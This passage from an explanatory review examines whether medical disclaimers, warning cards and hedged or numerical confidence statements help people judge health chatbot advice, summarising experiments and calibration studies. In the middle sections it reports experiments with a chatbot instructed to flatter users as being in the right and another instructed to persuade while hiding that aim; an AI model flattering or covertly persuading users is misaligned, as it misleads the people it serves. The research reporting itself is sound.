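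It matters more whether disclaimers appeared on the answers people should have doubted. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have been little help to patients deciding which answers to believe.

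Disclaimers were somewhat more common when images showed more serious findings. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 34% of its answers about mammograms and in 52% of those about the most suspicious scans. But a serious finding isn't necessarily an uncertain one. A woman whose scan probably shows cancer needs an urgent appointment, and "I am not qualified to interpret this" might give her a reason to put it off.

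Newer answers also contain cautions that are more useful than a disclaimer. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 541 answers mentioned benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that can cause dependence. All but two included a warning about dependence, a time limit or an explanation that the drugs weren't a first choice. Patients can act on these cautions, which would also be good advice coming from a doctor.

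On this evidence, dropping "I am not a doctor" seems fairly minor if the answer still includes a good referral, although that depends partly on whether disclaimers make people more careful. An answer with neither a disclaimer nor a referral is more worrying. Mistral Small 4 failed to recommend a professional in 38% of its answers to patients and almost never included a disclaimer.

The two views also overlap. Sharma and colleagues propose disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the case, so a mole that has started bleeding would need a different disclaimer from a mild sunburn. If the disclaimer for the mole tells the patient to see a doctor this week, it is also a referral. Flathers and colleagues plan to repeat their audit as new models come out, which should show whether referrals begin to disappear as well.

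## Whether disclaimers make users more careful

Models' answers now rarely include a medical disclaimer, but many chatbot apps still display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. A careful patient follows good advice and checks or rejects bad advice, so a warning has to do more than lower trust in the chatbot. Several recent experiments have tested whether warnings lower trust, but few have tested whether they help people tell good advice from bad.

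### A short warning and a long one

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual disclaimer with much fuller warnings in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. All participants saw the same five conversations in a simulated chatbot, with answers written by ChatGPT. The topics were a blood test suggesting pre-diabetes, months of low mood, loneliness in a new city, knee arthritis and healthy eating.

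The baseline group of 116 people saw only the usual line. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, explained it and showed a health conversation in which a chatbot's answer was inappropriate. In one example, a user mentions a partner and the chatbot assumes that the user has a husband. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five groups:

| Group | Warning |
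|---|---|
| Baseline | "AI can make mistakes" |
| General | Cards about the risks of language models |
| Health-specific | Cards about the risks of using language models for health |
| General, with causes | The general cards, plus cards on why the risks arise |
| Health-specific, with causes | The health cards, plus cards on why the risks arise |

The cards on causes covered points such as how a model uses probability to generate text and how hard it is to trace its claims to a source.

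Afterwards, participants rated 11 statements about trust from 1 to 5, including "I would not hesitate to use the information they supplied me". A single question asked how confident they were "in deciding when and whether to use LLMs" for health information. Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to lower trust and raise this confidence:

| | Baseline | Any cards | Cohen's *d* (95% confidence interval) |
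|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.13 | 2.73 | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) |
| Confidence about when to rely on AI | 3.97 | 3.85 | −0.14 (−0.35 to 0.07) |

Trust fell by 0.4 points, close to a medium effect. The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones did (*d* = 0.26), even though both sets used examples about health. Explaining the causes made no significant difference. Confidence didn't rise, and the confidence interval is consistent with at most a tiny gain, so a larger study probably wouldn't have found a useful one.

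The difference matters because people trust or distrust a chatbot as a whole but decide whether to rely on it one question at a time. Someone who has read the cards may still need to know whether two tablets are safe together. If they have learned only that chatbots are worse than they thought, they might give up on a tool that explains test results well, or keep using it as before but feel uneasy. One participant wrote that "we can and should verify all important information before acting". Zhou and colleagues noticed that participants who wrote comments like this rarely mentioned what they would verify or how.

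However, people can feel confident about when to rely on a chatbot without being good at judging it. The researchers also asked two questions that tested knowledge of language models. In the baseline group, the people who knew least trusted the models most and felt surest about when to use them. For those people, a loss of confidence might be an improvement. After seeing the cards, only people who knew more about the models felt more confident than similar people in the baseline group. That pattern is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001), even allowing for the number of combinations the researchers tried. But it doesn't show that anyone made better decisions, because the conversations contained no deliberate errors and nobody had to decide whether to act on an answer.

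The cards' effect also varied by use. They reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions (*d* = 0.29) and for help in living with a condition (*d* = 0.30). They made almost no difference for company when lonely (*d* = 0.07), perhaps because a warning about factual errors has little bearing on whether a conversation is comforting. Every group still preferred the chatbot for that use.

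Every group got some warning, so the experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" works better than no warning. The cards were also far longer than the notices chatbots normally display. Participants answered the questions soon after reading the cards, so the fall in trust might not last a week.

### Why an even fall in trust is no gain

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of right advice and 100 pieces of wrong advice. The table uses invented figures to compare a warning that makes people doubt everything equally with one that improves their judgement. A good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice:

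| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Even fall in trust | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Better judgement | 80 | 30 | 150 |

When a warning makes people equally less likely to follow right and wrong advice, they avoid 20 pieces of wrong advice but also reject 20 pieces of right advice, so they make no more good decisions than before. If the chatbot is usually right, as most useful chatbots are, they make fewer. A questionnaire about trust could easily miss the difference between the two warnings, because people might report lower trust after either. To tell the warnings apart, researchers have to give people both right and wrong advice and record which advice they follow.

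*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer outside health. The 400 participants answered logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, then answered again. Some saw a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice. Others saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, or got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

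These measures could reduce over-reliance, but they mostly reduced useful reliance too, as in the middle row of the table. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. People did change their behaviour by relying on the advice less, but they generally didn't get better at choosing which advice to take. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support the claim in a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which cites it as direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

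*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to a model's answers made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. This is the desired result, and it makes sense because readers can check a source.

A label can also make judgement worse. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight social media posts about food and disease, four true and four false. GPT-4 wrote all eight, but only some, chosen at random, carried a red notice identifying them as AI-generated. The notice made true posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and made false posts more credible.

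Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of AI as objective, which helps false claims, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which hurts true ones. A simpler possibility is that the notice merely made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that readers already found credible and false posts that they already doubted, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle. In either case, readers who saw the notice were worse at telling the posts apart. However, the notice was an identity disclosure, not a disclaimer, and people only rated the posts.

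### Fifteen health conversations

For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot in August 2025. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever, with three on each. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were inaccurate. Seven of the 15 included a disclaimer.

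Inaccurate advice lowered trust by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, a far larger effect than any warning in these studies had. But some of the errors were crude, such as an assurance that heartburn is never dangerous. Still, 11% of people agreed that the heartburn advice was accurate, and 36% agreed with an answer that attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration. People would probably notice fewer of the subtler mistakes that a good chatbot makes.

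The results for disclaimers are hard to interpret. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for answers without one. The 41% may be a mistake, because the percentages Denecke and Gabarron report for that exchange leave more than a fifth of the responses unaccounted for.

Whether people wanted a second opinion seems to have depended more on how bad the advice was than on whether it had a disclaimer. For four of the five inaccurate answers, between 74% and 89% of people wanted one, and only one of those four answers had a disclaimer. Among the answers with a disclaimer, the lowest figure was 50%, for accurate advice about a rash. People may have judged the advice by whether it sounded right and paid the disclaimer little attention.

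The study's design can't confirm this. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so people could have become more suspicious or more bored as they went along. Denecke and Gabarron also didn't test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, so their results can't separate a disclaimer's effect from that of the answer it came with. The disclaimers varied in wording, and the researchers judged accuracy without asking a clinician. They didn't observe whether anyone sought a second opinion. The two-point drop is so large that people were probably responding to the bad advice, but the study provides little evidence about whether disclaimers work.

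### A flattering chatbot and a persuasive one

Two larger experiments, neither of them about health, randomised the warning itself. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

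- A basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A stronger label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The strongest label added that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (*d* = 0.18 and 0.16) and in its performance (0.11 for both), and made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But neither of these stronger labels significantly reduced people's conviction that they had been in the right, or increased their willingness to apologise or make amends.

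The researchers conclude that the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot without reducing its influence. Their results support a weaker claim, that the labels clearly had little effect on its influence but may have reduced it slightly. The strongest label reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as it reduced their trust in the chatbot's performance. Only the reduction in trust was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The confidence interval for the reduction in belief also reaches 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth finding.

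The same could happen with a health chatbot. A patient who wants to stop taking a tablet might consult a chatbot that agrees the side effects sound unbearable. A banner warning that the chatbot may flatter users might lower the patient's opinion of it, yet still leave them pleased that it agreed with them.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a political chatbot on 1,500 British adults in late July 2026, days before Article 50 began to apply. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, and participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One group saw no notice. Another saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout it. A third saw the same badge with further information, including the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and the chatbot's instructions,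 which included hiding that aim.

| Notice | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although nearly 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. They learned nothing from it because nearly everyone knew the chatbot was AI even without a label. The chatbot's purpose was less obvious, and learning it cut the chatbot's influence by half.

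A patient who has opened a health chatbot knows that it is AI and has probably heard that AI makes mistakes. A notice that a drug company pays for the chatbot would be far more useful than a reminder of this, because the patient couldn't work that out from the conversation.

But disclosing the intent to persuade didn't necessarily improve people's judgement. The researchers estimated that it reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, but they didn't examine whether it did so mainly when the arguments were weak. If a health service put a similar notice on a chatbot that encourages vaccination, some parents might discount accurate information along with the encouragement. The notice could still be justified, because people have a claim to be told when someone is trying to change their minds.

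### Why people may not act on a disclaimer

The most obvious reason disclaimers can fail to make users more careful is that users don't take them in. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes an experiment in which German speakers read an AI-written article about social media and mental health. Most of them first read a disclaimer, a short text about AI on a page of its own, and then had to pick out which two of four statements it had contained. Of the 665 people who had passed the other checks, 154 (23%) failed this one. The failure rate among those who saw a disclaimer was higher, because the 665 include people who saw none. A parent with a feverish child is even less likely to take in small print below a chat than participants who had just been shown the disclaimer on its own page.

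Noticing isn't enough, though, as the political experiment showed. Almost everyone remembered the AI label, and it still had no effect.

Repeating a disclaimer may make matters worse by causing warning fatigue, of which "banner blindness" is one form. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five health questions a week, 95% of the answers are right, and the same disclaimer appears under every answer. In a year they see it 260 times, 247 of them under correct answers. Because the disclaimer is identical under the 13 wrong answers, it can't help the user identify them, and the user loses little by ignoring it.

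None of these experiments measured warning fatigue, because they showed people a disclaimer in a single session. The paper on the political experiment acknowledges that even its disclosure of intent might become less effective with repetition. A proper test would follow users for weeks and vary how often the disclaimer appears. It would include some wrong answers late in the study, to see whether people who had seen the disclaimer 100 times were less likely to catch them than people who had seen it once.

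A third possibility is that people take an admission of weakness as a sign of quality. A chatbot that displays "this may be inaccurate" can seem honest, and people tend to trust honest advisers. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can raise confidence in this way. In the study, 52 people read short texts about finance, medicine and AI and gave 378 ratings in total. The texts had no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in plain or bold type, or a banner at the top.

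The evidence that disclaimers make people trust the texts more is thin. It comes from written comments, including one from a participant who felt that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Todkar doesn't report whether people trusted the texts more with a disclaimer than without one. The ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced people are also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those who saw the banner. Todkar also finds signs of "banner blindness" in the texts about AI, but the difference between the banner and no disclaimer was only 0.01 points.

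Henestrosa's experiment is better evidence, with 512 people in the final analysis. A disclaimer about AI's limitations raised the credibility of the article's supposed author by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, while a basic description of AI made no difference compared with no disclaimer. But a disclaimer about AI's strengths also raised credibility, and one that covered both strengths and limitations didn't clearly raise it. If candour alone explained the increase, the combined disclaimer should have raised credibility too. Any extra detail might make a source seem more credible, or the results might be partly due to chance. *Always Check Important Information!*, the article that first reported this experiment and two others, found no effect of the type of disclaimer on how people judged the text itself.

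Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, that cards about AI's limitations lowered trust. Their cards showed errors in particular answers, whereas Henestrosa's participants read general statements, such as that language models have no real understanding. One of Zhou's participants wrote that some answers had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". People may respond well to a general admission of weakness but worry when they see specific errors.

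Finally, people may notice a disclaimer and believe it but not know what to do about it. A smoking warning has an obvious remedy, which is to stop, but "AI can make mistakes" could mean that the patient should ring a pharmacist, read the leaflet, ask the chatbot again or close the app. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond. If a disclaimer doesn't explain how to check medical advice, patients often can't do it, because they lack the knowledge they came to the chatbot to get.

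Some users also assume that the risk falls mainly on other people. A participant in the same experiment wrote that none of the risks were "of large concern to me personally" but worried about other people. Another suspected that, because they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, they would not see anything as bad as the examples.

### The case for keeping disclaimers

Bo and colleagues provide the best experimental support for disclaimers. On the logic questions, a standing disclaimer was the simplest of their three measures and the only one that improved appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad. They cite earlier classroom work in which a similar disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. The benefit didn't extend to the questions about photographed jars of jellybeans, and each participant answered only two logic questions, so it may not carry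 over to medicine. But a disclaimer may help when people can check the advice themselves, since rereading a logical argument can reveal a mistake, while looking longer at a photograph of jellybeans mostly can't.

A fixed disclaimer also has the advantage of appearing even when the AI is wrongly sure of its answer. A uniform drop in trust can be worthwhile too, if people start out trusting a chatbot far too much and a wrong answer could kill them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the cards seemed to lower trust most among people who knew least about AI, although the result was weak and could be due to chance. New users and people who rarely read about technology may still learn something from a disclaimer that others find tedious.

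The small studies that found no clear effect could also have missed a useful one. Suppose that 20% of people check a chatbot's health advice without a disclaimer and 20.5% do with one. A service that gives ten million health answers a week would then see 50,000 more checks each week. But an experiment would need about 101,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, by the same formula as for the refill trial, and none of these studies came close to that size.

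Disclaimers can also improve decisions by making people check a chatbot's advice more often, even if they check good and bad advice equally. Reading the leaflet or ringing a pharmacist should usually confirm good advice and often expose bad advice, whereas people who simply distrust the chatbot would reject good advice too. The main drawback of checking is the extra time it takes.

That is a good reason to keep a disclaimer but change what it asks people to do. "Check any dose against your leaflet" is about as short as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" and much easier to follow. It would still be the wrong instruction in an emergency, when there is no time to check.

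## Saying in a few words how sure the advice is

An uncertainty statement can be as short as a disclaimer, but it applies to a single piece of advice, so the writer has to work out why that advice is uncertain.

### Three reasons for doubt

Sometimes medicine doesn't have the answer. Sometimes it does, but the chatbot lacks a fact about the patient. And sometimes the chatbot has everything it needs and may still have made a mistake. Each calls for different words:

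| Reason for doubt | What the patient needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine doesn't know | A number or a range | "A cough after a cold usually clears up within three to four weeks." |
| The chatbot lacks a fact about the patient | A question | "Are you pregnant?" |
| The chatbot may have made a mistake | A check | "Make sure the box says amlodipine." |

*The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine* distinguishes irreducible uncertainty, which is about things no one can know, from reducible uncertainty, which is about things someone could find out. Asking more questions about a cough won't reveal the day it will stop, but asking whether the user is pregnant can reverse the advice on a medicine.

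*Navigating the uncertainty* includes a taxonomy by Han and colleagues that distinguishes probability from ambiguity, among other sources of medical uncertainty. Probability means that doctors know how often something happens but not to whom, so they can honestly give a single figure, such as 1 in 10. A range is more honest when there is ambiguity, because the evidence is thin or the studies conflict.

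The reasons for uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. *‘I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!’* summarises the work of the sociologist Renée Fox, who distinguished a doctor's own ignorance from the limits of medical knowledge and added a third type for doctors who can't tell which of the two explains their doubt. Chatbot developers have a similar problem when a model gives an answer a low probability, since the evidence may be thin or the patient may have left something out.

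### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment on hedged medical answers. In September 2023, the researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Participants could look things up wherever they liked. The researchers also showed 290 of them answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapting these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot.

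One group saw answers without any hedges. In the other two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). Four of the eight answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers chose at random which ones to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

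| | No hedges | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | Not asked |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less, and their own accuracy rose by about nine points. These people were also less willing to use the system, although they rated its trustworthiness about the same. The impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's unclear".

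People without the AI did best because the AI was wrong half the time. Of those without it, 93% said they had searched the web for their answer, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

An exploratory analysis shows where the hedges helped. These are the shares of final answers that were correct:

| | AI's answer without a hedge | AI's answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
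| First-person group, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal group, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the group that saw no hedges answered correctly 33.0% of the time. The group that saw first-person hedges answered correctly 43.6% of the time even when the wrong answer had no hedge. "I'm not sure" seems to have made people warier of the whole system, which would also explain why they were less keen to use it. The impersonal hedge seems to have affected only the answers it was attached to.

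The hedges did more good than harm partly because the AI was so often wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge cost 3.0 points of accuracy on right answers and gained 8.4 on wrong ones. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, hedging at random breaks even when

*p* × 3.0 = (1 − *p*) × 8.4

which gives a *p* of about 0.74. For an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same random hedges would lower people's accuracy by about two points. For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 0.57. These figures are rough, and they count every mistake as equally harmful, but they suggest that a good chatbot shouldn't scatter "I'm not sure" among its answers.

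The wording also affected what people thought caused the doubt. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. More of the impersonal group attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information (51.5% versus 41.3%). A chatbot could reasonably use "I" when it may have misread something and say "studies disagree" when they do, though many readers won't notice the difference.

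Hedges also encouraged people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. These people were paid to answer set questions in one session, whereas someone worried about their own chest pain might search more, or panic.

### Putting the hedge on the right answers

Hedges are more useful when they appear mostly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this outside medicine. When the researchers hedged exactly the answers they knew to be wrong, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed.

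A real system can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so in a second version the researchers placed hedges using a measure of the AI's uncertainty. Of these hedges, 69% were on wrong answers. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for right answers that were hedged by mistake, and rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, for wrong answers that weren't hedged. These differences are based on few answers and weren't statistically significant overall, but the rise makes sense because people who are used to hedges may assume an answer without one is safe.

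Good placement depends partly on the AI's calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The ECE is

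(60 ÷ 100) × |0.75 − 0.90| + (40 ÷ 100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

The whole error comes from the confident answers. But the ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough.

A low ECE also isn't enough. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and says it is "80% sure" of every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

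According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the AUC for realistic factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. That is too low to filter out errors without also losing many correct answers. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy on health questions

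Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
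| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but less well calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject. The models' average expected calibration error was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, which covers much of what healthy people ask about.

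Chance inflates these figures a little. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time and always gave its confidence as 90% would still average an ECE of about 0.024 on tests of 100 questions. Boie and colleagues also read too much into ECE when they equate a value of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong answer in ten. A model that was right 95% of the time but always gave its confidence as 85% would have the same ECE, though only 5% of its answers would be wrong.

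A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, did worse on a harder test. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested it in late September 2026 on 1,373 exam-style questions. It gave its answers an average 97.3% probability of being correct, but only 82.7% were, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.146. When it gave a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right 41.1% of the time. It gave a probability of 90% or more for three-quarters of its wrong answers.

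The test included 277 questions for which none of the medical options was right. Some lacked necessary information, and 100 concerned an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly, and about three-quarters of its errors were on the 277. For 162 of the 277, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", which GPT-6 Sol picked only 8.6% of the time.

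This matters more for patients than for students, because patients often leave out facts needed to answer their questions, while exam writers usually supply them. "Can I take this with my other tablets?" can't be answered until the patient names the tablets. A warning in the chatbot's instructions can help. In earlier work that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of unanswerable questions with a basic prompt, and between 44.4% and 51.8% when the prompt warned that some might have no answer.

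The same paper also shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and doesn't write text, had an ECE of only 0.063 on these questions. Yet among the most confident half of each model's answers, GPT-6 Sol's were at least as accurate as Jev's. On hard diagnostic cases, about a quarter of the answers that Jev rated at 90% or more were wrong.

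Some chatbots are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested chatbots' readings of heart traces. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, and ChatGPT's was 75.1% and 72.7%. A patient couldn't use either chatbot's confidence to decide whether to go to hospital.

Calibration also doesn't reliably improve with each release. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 general questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Five scored worse than a system that guessed at random and gave its actual chance of being right as its confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest Google models in the test.

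A model's stated confidence may partly measure how likely it is to commit to an answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then either commit to the answer or withhold it. The rating was much better at predicting whether the model would commit than whether the answer was right.

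Developers can get better confidence estimates from the probabilities a model computes internally than from the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found the internal probabilities better calibrated in every model it tested, though for GPT-4o the difference was tiny. These probabilities may still need adjustment. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small models that anyone can download, whose internal probabilities had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.242 and 0.486. Rescaling the probabilities with a single number removed 82% to 93% of that error.

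A clinic therefore shouldn't show patients a chatbot's percentage estimate of how sure it is unless someone has checked such estimates against its accuracy on similar questions. The evidence from GPT-6 Sol suggests that answers marked "85% sure" could be wrong more often than right.

### What readers think the model knows

Even a well-calibrated model helps only if readers can tell how uncertain it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information readers miss. They asked 301 Americans to read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o on general knowledge and academic subjects, and to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities.

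Readers who saw ordinary explanations thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' estimates had AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing (0.5). These models are now old, but newer ones can still write a fluent explanation for a doubtful answer.

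Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* similarly found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. If the extra sentences only justify the answer, a shorter message may therefore be safer as well as easier to read.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They selected the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

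But readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across those experiments, they chose the same option as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Readers could tell that an answer was unreliable but didn't have a better one.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where participants could search the web, hedges did improve people's answers. The two experiments differed in other ways, but web access is probably the main reason for the different results. A patient who reads "I'm not sure" with no leaflet and no number to ring is closer to the participants who had only their own knowledge. When a chatbot hedges, it should also give the patient a way to settle the doubt.

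### How HealthBench grades hedging

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 test conversations about health, has a theme called "responding under uncertainty". Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and +10 points. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain, the score is

score = points from all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

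with anything below zero counted as zero. In one of their examples, a user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. Dr. Info, the assistant made by the researchers' own company, replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little, listed possible causes and recommended a professional. It got 5 points for hedging and 5 for the recommendation, which was full marks.

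An overconfident claim can greatly lower an answer's score under this kind of scheme. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a paper on training models with similar criteria, includes a question about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points if it claims that the tea works as well as antidepressants. If it had earned 10 of 20 available points for everything else, that claim would reduce its score from 0.5 to zero.

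Doctors also tagged HealthBench conversations by whether the uncertainty was reducible (missing context or an ambiguous question), irreducible (medicine doesn't know) or absent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree about whether an answer met a criterion, while irreducible uncertainty made no difference.

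Doctors apparently agree fairly well on how a chatbot should say that the medical answer is unknown, but less well on what it should do when the patient has left something out. One doctor may want it to ask a question first, while another may prefer general advice straight away. However, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

HealthBench grades whether a hedge seems appropriate to doctors, not whether it is calibrated. A model could earn full marks for writing "this is probably viral" without anyone checking how often the illnesses it describes this way turn out to be viral.

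### Words, numbers and ranges

Words are easy to read and hard to pin down. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers with different openings:

| Opening | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

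Few writers would expect a 32-point difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". A model that varies its phrasing for style could change what patients do even when the evidence is the same. The 4% is also far below the 73.4% agreement that Kim and colleagues found for answers that opened with a first-person hedge. Those answers came with a paragraph of detail and links, which probably influenced participants more than the first few words did.

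Numbers are more precise, but even experts often misread them, as Kim and colleagues point out. Expressing uncertainty in numbers can also reduce trust less than expressing it in vague words. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people saw a figure with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that it could be higher or lower. Both groups recognised the uncertainty. Trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

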